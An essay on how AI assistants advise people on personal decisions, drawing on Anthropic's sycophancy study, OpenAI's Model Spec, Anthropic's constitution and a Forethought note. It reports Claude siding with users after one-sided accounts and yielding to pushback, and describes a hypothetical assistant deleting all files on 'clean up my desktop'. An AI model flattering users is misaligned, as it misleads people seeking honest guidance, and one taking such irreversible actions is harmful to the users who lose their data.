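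It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Because relationships were a much more common topic, they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side of a story. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't agree that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" a user based only on the user's account, or that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

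A clarifying question only partly solves this problem, because the user's answer still gives only their side of the story. A conditional recommendation may work better if its conditions are factual. For example, an assistant could advise one thing if the partner does this in every argument and another if it happened once in a bad week. The user can then compare both descriptions with what they remember, although their memory may still be biased.

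Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's replies (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Part of this difference may come from the grading. One criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail it in a conversation where nobody challenges it.

Extra pushback can explain very little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, although Anthropic suggests it is a partial cause. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations and in 15% elsewhere. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by nine percentage points, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred should raise the rate by only about half a point. The rate for relationships was 16 points above the average. One-sided accounts seem a more likely cause, though Anthropic doesn't report how much they contributed.

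Pushback also matters when an assistant states its value assumptions, because stating them invites users to disagree. Suppose the assistant recommends job A and adds that it assumes the money matters more than the time. If the user replies, "No, I'd rather be home," the assistant should switch to job B. If the user instead says, without giving a reason, that the drive won't take an hour, the assistant should keep its estimate. A model that has learned to hold firm, or to agree, could get one of these cases wrong. Anthropic doesn't report separate figures for these two kinds of pushback.

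Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship conversations and trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on them. To test the new models, researchers gave them real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the artificial conversations caused the improvement.

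### After the conversation

Neither study shows whether people chose well. If someone asks about two jobs on Monday and signs a contract on Friday, the transcript contains only Monday's conversation. Even if the user later reported taking one of the jobs, a researcher would need to know what they wanted from a job to judge whether it suited them.

Anthropic notes that it also can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of cases, people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so their alternative to a flawed answer may have been no advice.

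The records don't show which strategy people would have preferred either, because each user saw only the reply they got. A user who thanks Claude for recommending job A might have preferred a question about their evenings. Neither study reports how often Claude asked a question, listed options or made a recommendation.

Researchers could count these strategies in old transcripts, but comparing how satisfied users seemed after each one would be misleading. Claude may ask more questions when a request is vague or difficult, and those conversations might go worse whatever it did. The same problem arose with the research agents that stated their assumptions. A developer could avoid it by randomly assigning strategies to users who had agreed to take part, then contacting them a few weeks later. Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews, which would show what people did but not how things would have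 gone for them with a different strategy.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

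The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five main values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should use context. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. The February 2025 version also paired these two strategies, in a guideline that Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

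For the job request, this rule counts against a plain recommendation based on an unstated assumption that the user cares most about money. But it allows both a clarifying question and a stated value assumption, and doesn't settle which is better. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also reports that GPT should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if possible. Covering every reading is closer to a conditional recommendation.

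In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave more guidance on this choice, telling the assistant to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles the value-of-information rule but doesn't use numbers.

OpenAI also tries to limit how far a model acts on its own idea of what the user wants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT can mention things the user may have overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So it could remind someone set on job A about the 330 hours of driving, but if they still want help accepting the offer,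 it should help.

Other rules concern stored preferences. Cornelißen reports that a model shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a user once asked for a shorter recipe, a model that followed these rules wouldn't take that as a reason to leave the tradeoffs out of career advice.

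Anthropic published a constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). During training, Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticize and revise its own replies. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, because a model can apply a rule badly in an unforeseen situation, but it keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes behaviors.

The Decoder reports that the constitution favors advice with "real information based on our specific situation" over excessive caution, and quotes a line about treating users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". An assistant can't fit advice to a situation it doesn't know, so this is a reason to ask when the user has said very little. It is also a reason not to list options only to avoid committing to an answer.

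The two companies agree that the decision belongs to the user, though neither rules out a recommendation from the assistant. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. In a March 2026 article, it explained that it has models follow instructions rather than their own view of what benefits society because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Anthropic also counts preserving autonomy as part of good guidance.

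The larger difference is how much each company leaves to the model's judgment. A developer can check a rule like "state the assumption or ask" by counting how often a model does neither. It is harder to check whether a model used good judgment about when to ask. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model's behavior more predictable and easier to test.

Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. Cornelißen notes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and earlier tests found that many models seldom ask for clarification unless the prompt tells them to. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. The job request is one of the harder cases, because asking, stating an assumption and giving conditional advice are all reasonable.

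### Forethought's draft text

Forethought's research note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 17, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for giving advice. Its author imagined people asking an assistant about important decisions, wrote the replies an ideal assistant would give, and compared them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The real assistants often gave a detailed analysis before they had enough context to help.

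The author then drafted text that a developer could add to a model spec or constitution. It says that the assistant will often need to ask clarifying questions before giving advice, but that it should give a recommendation if the user wants one and it has enough context. For example, someone who asks about the two jobs and adds that they would give up a lot of money to be home by six has probably supplied enough context, so the assistant should recommend job B.

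When a decision is unusually important, the draft also has the assistant ask about how the user is making it, such as whether they should decide so quickly, alone, or with the information they have now. For the two jobs, the assistant might ask when the user has to reply and whether they have talked to employer A about working from home. A question about money and time wouldn't bring up either point.

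Forethought warns that this kind of questioning "could be annoying if unwanted, or if done too frequently", so the draft suggests saving it for decisions where the stakes are especially high. Before challenging how a user sees a decision, the draft also suggests, the assistant should consider whether the user would thank it for doing so, now or in hindsight. A user who wants a quick answer may be irritated by a question about working from home but grateful for it a year later.

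In one example, a product manager at the bank Monzo feels restless and asks what else they could do. The ideal reply describes four directions, including starting a company and joining a smaller one, then asks what is behind the restlessness and suggests possible answers, such as boredom, money or a wish for more meaningful work. The question is probably less of a burden this way, because the user gets something useful first and doesn't have to answer from scratch.

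Another example goes beyond the four strategies. An executive at OpenAI has to divide computing power among several teams and doesn't want a longer decision process. The assistant leans toward giving more to the AI alignment team, then discloses that it is partly thinking of the benefits to society, not only of the company's near-term priorities. This is like a stated value assumption, except that the value is the assistant's own. The closest parallel is Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative doctor, who argues for certain values. Forethought's draft is more cautious, since it tells the assistant not to push users toward any particular view and to hold back if they would find the point preachy.

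The author spent only a couple of days on the note and calls its conclusions "very tentative". They also wrote the scenarios and the ideal replies themselves. No users compared those replies with the real ones, so the note makes a case for this way of giving advice but doesn't test it.

### Questions before long tasks

Asking a clarifying question is more worthwhile when an assistant is about to do a lot of work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it has misunderstood what the user wants, and that a question the user could answer in one minute would clear this up. If the assistant needs 20 minutes to write a report, asking first saves an average of six minutes of wasted work. If it needs ten seconds to write a short reply, asking saves an average of three seconds, so it would do better to answer and let the user correct it.

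That calculation assumes the user is still there. Someone who starts a long task and goes to lunch may come back to find an unanswered question and no report. An assistant could avoid this by asking before the user leaves, or by stating its assumption and starting with the parts that don't depend on it.

In OpenAI's examples, the risk is instead that the assistant does something the user can't easily undo. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". A user who loses time to a poor report can ask for another one, but deleted files may be gone for good, so even a small chance of a misunderstanding can justify asking the user first.

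Cornelißen describes an example from the current version that shows how to avoid asking too often. An agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user gives permission once and hears from the agent only when something unusual happens. A travel assistant could handle priorities the same way. If a user told it to choose the cheapest flight unless that meant leaving before seven in the morning, it would need to ask only when the cheapest flight was that early.
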